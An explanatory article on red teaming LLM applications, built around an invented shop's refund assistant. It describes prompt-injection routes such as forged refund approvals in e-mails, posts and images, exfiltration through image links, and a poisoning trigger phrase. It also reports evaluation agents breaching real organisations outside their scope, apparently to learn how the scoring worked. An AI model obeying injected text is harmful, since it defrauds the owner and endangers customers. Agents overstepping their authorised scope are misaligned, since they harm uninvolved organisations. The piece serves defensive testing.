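# Red teams, blue teams and the OWASP Top 10 in the security testing of AI applications

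## What is tested, and the vocabulary of attack and defence

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with its owner's permission. The attackers are called the red team, and the blue team defends the system by preventing, detecting and containing attacks and repairing the damage. Armies and computer-security specialists used red teaming long before companies began applying it, around 2023, to large language models (LLMs), which generate text in products such as ChatGPT.

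A company that uses such a model has a whole LLM application to test, which is software with a language model as one component, along with the prompts its developers wrote, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can call and the permissions those tools carry. An application that chooses and carries out actions through its tools over several steps is an agent. Many testers take their list of things to try from the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of security risks. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) published the latest edition in August.

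### The example: a shop's support assistant

An invented example is an online shop that sells household goods and uses an AI assistant to answer customers' e-mail. The assistant can search the shop's help pages, look up order records and issue refunds of up to €100. Ordinary program code in the payment system enforces that limit, so nothing the model writes can raise it. Support employees can type instructions to the assistant in a console. Customers can post questions and answers under each help page, and the search returns those posts too.

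A customer writes that her €40 kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. The application places her e-mail after the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to be polite and to refund only damaged or missing goods. The model outputs a search request. The application runs the search, appends the results to the text and passes it all back to the model. The model requests the order record, and the application adds it in the same way. The model then outputs a refund call with an order number and an amount, which the payment system executes. Finally, the model writes a reply to the customer and a short summary for her file, which the assistant will retrieve the next time she writes.

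| Point in the request | Text that enters | Who may have written it | Effect outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail arrives | Subject, body, attachments | Anyone who knows the address | None yet |
| Help search | Help pages and the posts below them | Shop staff, any customer | None |
| Order look-up | Name, address, delivery note | Whoever placed the order | None, but personal data is now in the prompt |
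| Refund call | The payment system's confirmation | The shop's own software | Money leaves the shop |
| Reply | None | n/a | Statements, and perhaps data, go to an outsider |
| Case summary | None now; the summary enters later prompts | The model, out of everything above | A record that outlives the request |

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that is now usual in research on agents, which is to trust the system prompt and the user's direct input, and to treat everything else as untrusted, including e-mail, tool results and stored memory. The trust in user input comes with a reservation, because someone can trick a user into pasting in hostile text. In the shop, the trusted texts are therefore the system prompt and, with the same reservation, what employees type in the console. The order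 record looks like the shop's own data, but it contains a delivery note that a stranger typed. The case summary is worse in a way, because it looks like the shop's own work, but the model wrote it from the stranger's e-mail.

### Why instructions and data arrive together

All this text reaches the model through the same input. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as *F(p‖d)*, where *F* is the model, *p* is the developer's prompt, *d* is the outside data, and ‖ means that the application joins the two strings end to end. An attacker who controls *d* can write instructions there. Developers often build the joined text from templates with slots for the outside material, but *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the resulting boundary as "purely textual". The model has to infer from the text itself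 which parts carry authority.

A database query shows what is missing. Suppose the shop's website lets customers look up an order by number. If a careless programmer pastes whatever the customer types into the text of a query in SQL, the standard database language, a customer who types SQL instead of a number can run his own commands. This is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The program first sends the database a statement with an empty slot. The database parses the statement and fixes its structure before putting the customer's text in the slot. It then compares that text with order numbers and never executes it, whatever the customer typed.

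The fix depends on SQL's formal grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they occur. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model does not distinguish between data and instructions internally and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. In the shop's case, even perfectly labelling the text that came from outside would not settle what to do with it, because the customer's "I would like my money back" is both data and a request on which the assistant is supposed to act.

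Sources disagree somewhat about whether the comparison with SQL injection helps. Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, older flaws in which a system treats an attacker's data as instructions. David C considers the comparison dangerous because engineers who know SQL injection will expect an equally complete fix, and he doubts that one will ever exist. The two accounts agree on the mechanism, but his warning matters more for anyone planning tests, since fixing one successful injection does not prevent others.

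Model developers have tried to supply the missing boundary with role tags, which label each stretch of text as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. They then train the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the labels hold inside the model. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise from the model's internal states which tag was present. Then they ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probes gave the passages of model reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text. The tags had little effect because the model inferred each passage's role mainly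 from how the text sounded.

The conversation is a single case on one model, although the paper reports similar results for others. Probes measure a model's internal state, not its behaviour, but the behavioural evidence is consistent with their results. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Training does provide some protection, though. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary injected command in a web page, all but one of the models tested obeyed it in at most 2% of attempts. An attack designed to exploit role confusion succeeded in 56–70%.

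### Prompt injection, indirect injection and jailbreak

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is input that makes a model act against its developer's intent. The injection is direct when a user types it in, as when an employee of the shop enters text in the console that makes the assistant ignore the returns policy. Injection can also be indirect, arriving in content that the model reads while working. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) was an early exploration of this route in real applications. For example, a customer's e-mail might contain a complaint followed by a passage that poses as a notice from the shop and says the refund has been approved. The passage could also be in a post under a help page, which the model reads whenever a request retrieves it. The writer of the post then never contacts the assistant, and the person harmed may be another customer.

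David C prefers to model this as a confused deputy, a program that an outsider induces to use its privileges on his behalf. The fraudster cannot call the refund tool himself, so he induces the assistant, which can, to call it for him.

Not every deception is an injection. A customer who lies about a cracked kettle may well get €40 he is not owed, but the assistant has done what its developer intended, using false information, as a human clerk might have. Testers need to distinguish such lies from injections because a better boundary between instructions and data would not stop the lies from working.

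A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its safety rules forbid. For example, a customer might frame a question about the shop's cleaning products so that the assistant explains how to make a poisonous gas from them. The rule he gets round probably came from the company that trained the model, not from the shop. The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a prompt injection only when the attacker's text impersonates a role with more authority than the attacker has, for instance by imitating the system prompt. A jailbreak that relies on plain persuasion does not count. Many writers use the terms more loosely, so counts of "injections" from different sources may not be comparable.

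### The teams and where they come from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours of red and blue teams to *Kriegsspiel*, a Prussian tabletop war game that it dates to 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia's forces and red for the enemy's. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the American government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems in the 1980s, and companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work in the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies created units to challenge their own side's assumptions, and security testers began to cover the security of buildings and to try deceiving staff. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming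 exercise.

Majumdar and colleagues think that AI red teaming has lost part of its original purpose. Red teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone carried it out, but AI companies mostly use it to look for flaws in a finished model. A red team in the older sense would ask the shop whether its assistant needs the power to issue refunds at all.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, based on a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers covered standard stages of a security engagement such as scanning or vulnerability analysis. They argue that the two kinds of team should merge, because attackers target the weakest point whether or not it involves AI. Those who disagree hold that AI is fundamentally different from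 other software and that the habits of computer security would impose the wrong structure on a young field. For an application like the shop's, the case for merging looks strong, because a thief who wants refunds may find it easier to exploit a badly protected employee password than to trick the model.

Today's definitions come largely from government. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, an entry in the American standards institute's glossary, defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate an adversary in order to improve the defence by showing what successful attacks do and what works against them. It defines a blue team as either the defenders or a group of outside reviewers who look for weaknesses in a customer's network, often before a red team arrives. TaoSecurity's *Security Jersey Colors* (2007), a blog post by a security practitioner, used only the second meaning. The first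 has since become the usual one, and in the shop it includes the engineers who maintain the assistant and the staff who watch for odd refunds.

Somebody also has to authorise the exercise, supervise it and be able to stop it. NIST's *White Team* defines the term in two senses. In the first, the white team are referees who help set the rules of engagement, the written limits of the test. In the second, they are the few people who know about an unannounced attack and keep it within its scope. TIBER-EU, a European framework for controlled attacks on banks and other financial firms, now uses the name "control team" instead, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*.

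In purple teaming, red and blue teams work through attacks together to improve the defence. The red tester shows the shop's engineer how the refund went through, and they look for the log entry that should have raised an alarm. Under TIBER-EU, purple teaming mainly follows a covert phase in which the blue team does not know about the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) makes clear that it does not replace that phase. A test cannot show whether defenders would have noticed an attack if they already knew it was coming.

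### Scans, penetration tests and benchmarks

People use "red teaming" loosely for several kinds of test. TaoSecurity's post treated it as another name for penetration testing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs red team tests at large financial firms, distinguishes the two: a conventional penetration test examines technical and configuration weaknesses, often of one system in isolation, while a red team test simulates an entire targeted attack on an organisation's people, processes and technology.

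| Test | Goal | Freedom of method | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Find known weaknesses | None: a tool runs stored checks | A list of possible weaknesses |
| Penetration test | Find and exploit weaknesses in an agreed system | Wide, within that system | Weaknesses, with proof and repairs |
| Benchmark | Measure and compare | None: everyone runs the same cases | A score |
| Red team exercise | Reach an adversary's objective | Any route the rules of engagement allow | An account of the attack and of the defenders' response |

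For LLM applications, the closest equivalent to a scanner is a tool such as garak, which is free and, according to NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, checks for over 120 categories of vulnerability. The shop could run it in an afternoon. A red team would instead get an objective, such as obtaining a refund on an order nobody placed, and might achieve it through the help-page posts, a delivery note or a gullible employee.

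A developer can patch a model against the prompts in a public benchmark, or train on them, so NVIDIA treats a low score as good evidence of weakness but a perfect score as no evidence of security. A red team, by contrast, looks for attacks nobody has tried. One success is enough to show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur. Repeated, fixed tests are useful for measuring that frequency.

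### Security and safety

Security testers check whether an adversary can gain money, data or control, or disrupt a service. Safety testers check whether the model produces harm, which can happen without an adversary. For example, if an honest customer asks how to clean her kettle and gets dangerous advice, that is a safety failure. A fraudster who extracts €90 through an injected e-mail has found a security failure, even if the assistant stays courteous throughout. Narisetty and colleagues similarly distinguish a chatbot that says something harmful, a failure of content, from an agent that does something harmful, a failure of authorisation.

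NVIDIA divides red teaming in much the same way. Its security side covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, and its content side covers outputs that break the rules for the model's behaviour. The content side includes "making promises on behalf of the model owner". If an attacker gets the shop's assistant to promise him €900 in writing, the payment system will block the payment, but he can still try to enforce the written promise.

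The post under the help page can cause both a security breach and a safety failure. An attacker could write it so that the assistant, when it retrieves the post, tells customers to confirm their card details at an address he controls. This is a security breach because the attacker gets the card numbers, and a safety failure because the assistant deceives and harms the customers it is answering. The assistant can do this without calling the refund tool or exceeding any permission the shop gave it, so a test that monitored only the refund tool would miss the attack.

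## Setting up the red team, the blue team and the control team

Before anyone attacks the shop's assistant, its owner must choose the attackers, decide what to tell them and the defenders, and name someone who can stop the test. For large European financial firms, the law settles most of these choices. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on how financial firms must withstand computer failures and attacks, requires the most important ones to undergo threat-led penetration testing. Specialists first study who might attack the firm and how, and testers then imitate those attackers on the systems the firm uses every day. Although it is called penetration testing, this is a full red team exercise. FMA's *DORA*, a guidance page from Austria's financial regulator, gives three years as the expected interval between tests.

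The European Commission set out the details in its 2025 regulation, which it modelled on TIBER-EU. The European Central Bank publishes that framework's main text, *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), and guidance for the separate roles. The shop is far too small for these rules to apply to it. A payment company, for instance, normally has to do the testing only if it handled more than €150 billion in each of the two previous years. The rules still give the shop a worked example, with an answer to each question about the teams and often the reason for it.

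### Employees, hired testers or a crowd

Employees are the easiest attackers to start with. They know the returns policy and the payment system, they can start right away, and no outsider sees customer data. Their weakness is that they also know the defenders. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with it. One of them said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for bugs along the same lines, "getting into their defense trap and being less creative".

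DORA allows a firm to use internal testers under certain conditions. The team needs a lead and at least two more members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group for the past 12 months. The firm must have a written policy on conflicts of interest and bring in external testers for every third test. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal. The specialists who study the likely attackers must always be outsiders.

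Hired testers have seen other companies' mistakes and have no colleagues to spare. They cost more, need time to learn the system and may see sensitive data while they learn it. The Commission therefore asks for a good deal of proof: five references, insurance against misconduct and negligence, a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two testers with two years each. Few testers could show five years of attacking LLM applications, since ChatGPT itself came out only in November 2022. The shop would have to accept longer experience in ordinary security together with recent AI work, and it should ask to see a past report. A report full of rude chatbot answers, with nothing on tools or permissions, would suggest that the testers had examined a model and ignored the application around it. (The Commission allows for such gaps. In exceptional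 circumstances a firm may hire testers who miss some criteria, if it takes measures against the added risk and records them.)

The third possibility is a crowd. In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to attack its product and pays for valid findings. One person interviewed by Ren and colleagues worked for a company that recruited unusually aggressive users to work among its professional red teamers. A crowd brings a wider variety of languages and habits than three professionals can, but the shop could not vet everyone or keep the test secret, and somebody would have to sort hundreds of reports, many of them duplicates. It would be reasonable to let a crowd attack a copy of the assistant filled with invented customers, but giving it access to the real order records would be harder to justify.

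For a first test, the shop might hire two outsiders and add one of its own engineers who did not build the assistant. The engineer would explain how refunds work, and the outsiders would question that explanation.

### The skills a team needs

The Commission's list of skills for external testers includes reconnaissance, writing exploits, deceiving staff, getting into buildings and knowing the client's business, but not machine learning. A team with only these skills could steal an employee's console password but might not know how to word a help-page post so that the model treats it as an instruction.

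In the dispute over whether AI and cyber red teams should merge, Sinha and colleagues use counts from an earlier review of published papers to show how far apart the two fields are. The counts cover only what researchers chose to write up, which may differ from what company teams do. For example, none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the parties agree on the scope and rules, but commercial testers may well agree on these without publishing them.

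The counts are only one argument for merging. Sinha and colleagues point out that individually safe components can become vulnerable when combined, and that insecure parts can form a secure system if it has the right controls around them. The shop's €100 limit is one such control. A tester who examined only the model would miss it, and one who examined only the payment code would not see why it mattered. Sinha and colleagues add that cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

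People who want AI specialists to stay separate have proposed separate centres for reporting AI flaws, and bug bounties with different rules. The precedents may reassure them less than they reassure Sinha and colleagues. Even Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that AI, unlike earlier software, fails in ways its makers did not predict, and that often nobody can explain a particular failure. An expert in cloud security has no special training for such failures. The AI specialist therefore needs enough time and her own methods, but she can have both inside a joint team. The shop needs her to work with the person who understands payment systems, because the refund attack involves both their fields.

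It also needs a subject expert. For tests of harmful content, Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting specialists such as psychologists or chemists. The shop sells cleaning products, so a chemist could tell it whether an alarming answer about mixing two of them is dangerous. An experienced support employee could do the same for refunds, since she knows which odd-sounding requests are routine.

### How much the attackers know

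A red team that starts with only the shop's e-mail address shows what a stranger could do. But it spends much of its paid time guessing, and its failure is only weak evidence that the shop is secure, because a real thief might keep trying for longer than the budget allows. If the shop gives the team the system prompt, the list of tools and the logs, the team will find more flaws per day, but a stranger may be unable to exploit some of them.

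Under DORA, the testers get the information a well-prepared attacker would have. Outside specialists spend about four weeks collecting leaked passwords, look-alike web addresses, staff members' posts and details of vulnerable software. They turn the results into attack scenarios, and the firm's control team picks at least three. Together, the scenarios must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. At most one of those chosen may rest on a speculative future threat.

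If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", meaning information or access that gets them past the obstacle. The test plan lists the possible leg-ups, and the testers' report records which ones they received. In the shop, the testers might try for two weeks to get a hostile post into the search results and fail. The control team could then insert the post itself to let them see what the assistant does after reading it. Their report would have to state that nobody had shown how a stranger could get the post there.

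The shop can give the red team knowledge of the system in stages, starting with what any customer can see and adding inside information later. This shows the shop what an outsider could do before the testers learn how the system works, and it makes the developers' assumptions less likely to guide the attack.

### Whether to warn the defenders

Under DORA the blue team does not know about the test, because a forewarned team would be more alert. Only the control team, the firm's management body, the testers, the outside specialists and the supervising authority may know about it, and where possible they refer to it by a code name. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), a firm that improperly tells its blue team may not receive the attestation that it completed the test.

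Secrecy is risky because defenders who believe an attack is real may shut down critical servers or call the police. The control team therefore needs a way to learn what the blue team is doing, and it intervenes if the response is about to harm the business or involve outsiders. The ECB's guidance on purple teaming suggests that the control team can avoid revealing everything at the first alarm by using a cover story, such as a local penetration test, or by pausing until the alarm subsides. It also warns against the common mistake of pausing and then repeating the attack that the defenders have just caught.

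Whether the shop tests openly or in secret depends on what it wants to learn. It can use a copy of the system to test openly which injections make the model call the refund tool, and engineers who know about the test can help the attackers read the logs. Testing whether anyone would notice twenty unusual refunds on a Friday evening requires secrecy, so the shop can run that much shorter test unannounced on the live system.

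### Who can stop the test

Someone must be able to stop the attack at once, but it should not be easy to stop it merely because the findings are embarrassing. DORA has separate rules for suspending the test and ending the attack phase. The leader of the control team may suspend the test on their own if it threatens to damage data or property or to disrupt important services. The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks, and ending it requires the agreement of the control team, the testers, the outside specialists and the authority's test managers.

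The ECB wants the control team to be as small as possible and independent of both the red and blue teams. The team's leader needs a deputy, direct access to senior management and a mandate to take full control of the testing process. An outsider can lead the team, but not one who works for the company supplying the testers. In the shop, the finance manager would be a good leader. She understands what a false refund costs, and nobody will judge her by how well the assistant performs. An engineer who knows the live system should be her deputy, with authority to switch off the refund tool.

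The main commitment is time. For a whole test, the ECB's estimates add up to 412 to 954 hours for the leader, spread over more than a year, and 248 to 528 hours for each other member.

| Phase | Usual length | Main work | Leader's hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 24 weeks | Set the scope, assess the risks, hire the testers | 4–8 |
| Threat intelligence | 4–6 weeks | Study likely attackers, choose scenarios | 8–16 |
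| Red team test | 14–15 weeks | Attack for at least 12 weeks, report weekly | 10–30 |
| Closure | 18 weeks | Tell the blue team, write reports, replay the attack, hold the purple exercise | 8–12 |

The ECB made purple teaming mandatory under TIBER-EU when it aligned the framework with DORA in 2025. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the red and blue teams must replay what each did, and the firm must hold a purple exercise on subjects that both teams choose. These can include attacks the testers ran out of time for.

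A limited form is possible earlier, but only if the test could not otherwise continue and the authority agrees. In one variant, called catch-and-release, the blue team reports each intrusion it detects. If the testers confirm that the intrusion was theirs, the blue team releases the blocked account or machine so that the attack can continue. The time spent this way counts towards the 12 weeks.

### What an AI application changes

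The shop cannot spend 900 hours of a manager's time on its support assistant, and a smaller test over six weeks would be proportionate. Other changes concern the technology and would also apply to a bank's assistant.

DORA tests run on live systems because a copy rarely reproduces the staff, old software and forgotten connections that attackers exploit. But a live test of the assistant could leave an injected instruction in a customer's case summary after the test ends, and a hostile post under a help page could reach a real customer within minutes. Testers should therefore run most attacks on a copy of the assistant and use live tests only for questions about detection that they cannot answer on the copy. The copy must use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions, or they will be testing a different application.

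The assistant may also respond differently to the same e-mail on different days. Sinha and colleagues advise planning randomised tests under different conditions to capture this variation. A DORA report records whether the testers reached each "flag", a target agreed in advance. The plan for testing the assistant must also leave time to repeat a successful attack and see how often it works.

The company that supplies the model may disrupt the test by replacing the model halfway through, or its monitoring may detect the attack and block the shop's account. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect people who test security in good faith, so the shop should get the supplier's permission beforehand. DORA allows staff of an outside supplier to join the control team. The same arrangement would let one person at the model company know about the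 test without alerting the colleagues who watch for abuse.

The testers may need protection from harmful output. Ren and colleagues heard about people who spent hours labelling violent or pornographic output, and most of the companies involved offered no formal psychological support. The shop's assistant is unlikely to produce much of that, but if the test includes harmful content, the shop should limit how much of it any one person reads.

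### How organisations weaken their own red teams

A company can make all these choices well in its plans and then undermine them. Ren and colleagues' interviews describe what happens after the first bad result.

The participants came from technology companies, outside testing firms, universities and government projects. The researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The researchers recruited them through social networks and referrals from other participants, and excluded people whose work did not concern harm to users. The study therefore gives more evidence about harmful content than about theft, and it shows how problems arise but not how common they are.

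The boundary between red and blue teams was often unclear in the study. One participant designed attacks, ran them, wrote up the results and recommended repairs. Another monitored an app's data, simulated attacks on it and worked out where and how to fix it. Combining the roles saves money, and the person who found a flaw can explain it directly. However, people may go easy on defences they suggested themselves, although the study did not measure whether mixed teams find fewer flaws. DORA keeps the roles apart during the attack and brings them together afterwards. The shop could afford to do the same by not giving one engineer both jobs in the same month.

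Ren and colleagues group the obstacles into three categories, the first of which is resistance. Eleven participants said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw requires expensive changes and delays the release. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. In another test, the testers found they could pause the sensors feeding an AI weather-prediction system, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. The leadership was furious and ordered the testers to stop.

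Ren and colleagues use "inertia" to mean that a team finds little because the organisation steers it away from looking. The tester caught in the developers' "defense trap" is one example. In another case, a manager told red teamers to use their imagination and skip any attack already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed it. This is especially bad advice for prompt injection, because a fix that blocks one wording of an attack may not block another.

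The third is "mediocracy", in which an organisation does just enough to satisfy a regulator. One participant tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive words. An engineer at an online retailer said that safety violations were common in his industry and that his company aimed to be "the second least" compliant, so that regulators would look at another company first.

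The red teams' low status made all of this worse. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns, who probably could not have delayed a product launch.

Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early in development, when changes are cheaper and people are less likely to see the attackers as a nuisance. Even with an early start, the testers whose manager wanted the blue team to win would have needed someone with enough authority to say no. In a DORA test, the public authority has that role, since the testers report to its managers every week and it must approve the plan. No public authority oversees the shop's test, but before the first attack the owner can state in writing that the manager responsible for the launch date may not end the test or edit the report.

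### Rules of engagement for the shop

The rules of engagement set out these choices as instructions. Under DORA, the test plan must name the permitted and forbidden techniques, the ethical limits on deceiving staff, the targets, the expected routes of attack and the schedule. Sinha and colleagues add duties for the client, including legal protection for testers who follow the rules and permission to publish flaws after a grace period. The shop's rules could read as follows.

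| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Obtain a refund on an order nobody placed; obtain another test customer's address; make the assistant send a test customer to a false payment page |
| Weeks 1–4 | Attack a copy of the assistant that holds invented customers and a dummy payment system. The engineers know. |
| Weeks 5–6 | Attack the live assistant, on weekdays from 9 to 17, through ten test accounts. The support staff and engineers do not know, except the deputy leader. |
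| Allowed | E-mails, attachments and delivery notes from test accounts; help-page posts on the copy; deceptive messages to support staff at their work addresses |
| Forbidden | Real customers' accounts; hostile posts on the live site; threats or bribes; flooding the service; any system belonging to the courier, the bank or the model's supplier |
| Money | Live refunds go only to accounts the shop owns, up to €500 in total |
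| Starting knowledge | Public information only. After ten working days, the control team may hand over the system prompt and the list of tools. |
| Personal data | A tester who sees a real customer's data stops, notes where it appeared without copying it, and telephones the control team |
| Stopping | The finance manager or her deputy can suspend the test at any time. Every tester must stop if a real customer receives a test message, if money leaves the shop or if an attack reaches a forbidden system. |
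| Records | Testers log every input, output, tool call, time and model version |
| Clean-up | Testers remove posts, accounts, stolen passwords and every case summary the test created. The deputy checks. |
| Disclosure | The shop reports flaws in the model to its supplier. Testers may publish 90 days later, without naming the shop. |

Some of these rules deliberately make the test less realistic. A real fraudster would post on the live help pages and work at weekends, when fewer people are watching. The shop accepts this limitation because a customer who types her card number into a false page could be harmed even if the page is part of a test, and because the person who can switch off the refund tool works on weekdays. The report should list these restrictions so that readers don't take two uneventful weeks of testing on the live system as evidence of how it would withstand an attack at the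 weekend.

The rule on disclosure matters because other companies may have the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues cite a method for extracting a model's training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which fixed the weakness, but Google later released models with the same one. The shop cannot repair the model it rents, and its supplier may not know of a problem until somebody reports it.

### Enforcing the limits in software

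A human tester who signs these rules understands that the courier's website is off limits, and he has a contract and a reputation to lose. Many teams now use software, including agents, for part of the attack. An agent receives the rules as text in its prompt and can fail to follow them, just as the shop's assistant can fail to follow the returns policy. It may also misjudge what it is permitted to attack.

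In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber-security evaluations. That same month, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. None of the organisations breached in these evaluations had agreed to be tested or had a control team to call.

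DORA's rules contain part of the remedy. They forbid testers to include systems outside the scope without authorisation, and the measures they list for testers include "scope and date kill switches", which disable attack tools outside the agreed targets or dates. The shop should likewise make the forbidden actions impossible wherever it can. The machine running the attack agent should be able to connect only to the copy of the assistant and the few services the test needs. The copy's mail server should deliver only to test addresses, and its refund tool should have no connection to the bank. Test passwords should expire on the last day of the test.

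Before the attack begins, the control team should test these barriers by trying to get past them, for example by sending an e-mail from the copy to an outside address and checking that it never arrives. The team also needs a way to stop the agent that does not depend on the agent's cooperation, such as cutting its network connection and cancelling its passwords. Typing "stop" into its prompt only adds another instruction for the model to interpret. The team should keep the logs on a separate machine that the agent cannot write to, so that it can reconstruct what happened if a barrier fails.

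## What the OWASP list contains and how it is ranked

The shop's testers still have to decide what to try, and many testers would begin with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP is best known for a similar ranking of risks in web applications, first published in 2003. Security certifications and company reviews now cite that ranking, according to Strategize Your Career's *Your AI assistant is a security risk*. OWASP's volunteers started the LLM list in 2023, and over 600 people from at least 18 countries have worked on it. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, lists Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros as leaders of the 2026 edition.

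OWASP wrote the list for developers, software architects, security teams and security executives. Each entry explains a risk, describes how an attack might happen and recommends defences. The latest edition is 122 pages long, up from 46, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

The OWASP Top 10 lists the ten risks that its contributors think generally deserve attention first in LLM applications, roughly in order of priority. Other things can still go wrong, and a risk in tenth place isn't necessarily small. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in 2026 even though OWASP widened the entry. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told the security company ReversingLabs that it fell only because everything above it had become more urgent. A particular application may need a different order. The shop rents its model and doesn't train it, so poisoned training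 data is less of a concern there than its fifth place suggests.

### The ten categories

DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes an OWASP diagram that arranges the ten categories in three rings. The outer ring holds three ways into an application, the middle ring holds four weaknesses that make a successful attack worse, and the centre holds three kinds of harm.

Prompt injection (LLM01) is the best-known way for an attacker to get into an AI application. The 2026 entry also covers instructions hidden in images or sound and instructions that persist in an application's memory. A fraudster could send the shop a photograph of a cracked kettle that includes small print saying a manager has approved the refund. If the assistant copied the supposed approval into the case summary, the assistant might rely on it again a month later.

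Supply chain (LLM04) covers the third-party models, training data, software packages and adapters that an application uses. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. An engineer at the shop might install a free connector between the assistant and the mail server that secretly sends its author a copy of every reply. DCOD reports a real case in which an unofficial package called postmark-mcp intercepted the e-mail of about 300 organisations.

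In data and model poisoning (LLM05), the attacker corrupts the material that a model learns from or an application retrieves. Suppose the shop trained its model further on old support conversations. A fraudster who had planted enough conversations in which an odd phrase came just before a refund could later use that phrase to get a refund.

The middle ring includes excessive agency (LLM03), which means the model can do more than its job requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists OWASP's three causes, and all of them could apply to the shop. Its refund tool might also be able to cancel orders (excessive functionality), work on any customer's order and not only the sender's (excessive permissions), or pay without anyone's approval (excessive autonomy). The €100 limit reduces the damage from one refund but doesn't stop a thief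 from collecting fifty refunds.

Hidden context exposure (LLM08) occurs when outsiders learn the hidden information an application gives the model, such as the system prompt, descriptions of its tools or internal policies. For example, if the shop's system prompt states that refunds under €20 need no photograph, a customer who extracts that rule can keep claims below the limit to avoid providing one. According to an SC Media article produced in partnership with the OWASP project, the project advises assuming that outsiders can discover this material and keeping passwords out of it.

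Vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09) concern search. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, which lets an application find passages similar to a question. If the shop stored case summaries in the same index as its help pages, a customer asking about a cracked kettle might receive details from someone else's file. Attackers who stole the index could also reconstruct the original text from the embeddings.

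Improper output handling (LLM10) means that other software uses the model's output without checking it. The employees' console might automatically load any picture that a reply links to. An injected instruction could make the model write a picture link that points to the attacker's server and contains a customer's home address. The console would send the address to that server when it loaded the picture.

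The harms in the centre begin with sensitive information disclosure (LLM02). For example, a stranger quotes someone else's order number, and the assistant tells him who placed the order and where she lives. In unbounded consumption (LLM06), the application uses far more computing than its owner planned for. An e-mail with long attachments costs its sender nothing, but it might make the assistant search, reason and retry until the shop has spent €1 on it. Ten thousand such e-mails over a weekend would cost the shop €10,000. The category also covers copying a model by querying it heavily, which affects the supplier more than the shop.

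Misinformation (LLM07) is false or misleading output that a person or a program treats as true. Even if nobody tries to deceive it, the assistant might misread a courier's note, conclude that a parcel went missing and refund €80 for a toaster that arrived safely.

The rings make the list easier to remember, but the categories overlap. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, notes that OWASP draws all four middle categories with dashed outlines because they can also belong to another ring. A compromised tool can be where an attack starts. The hostile post under the shop's help page could count as prompt injection, poisoning or a weakness of the search index. A false refund, which the shop fears most, does not fit any of the three harms in the centre very well.

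Before reading the list, Eric also wrote down the risks he considered most important: prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much. These matched four of the ten categories. Among those he missed were supply chain, poisoning, unbounded consumption and misinformation. He concluded that he had been following a single request through the application, and so had overlooked components corrupted before the request arrived, the bill for running the application, and the effect of wrong answers on people who believe them. A red team with the same habit would also find risks it had missed by reading the list, whatever the order of the entries.

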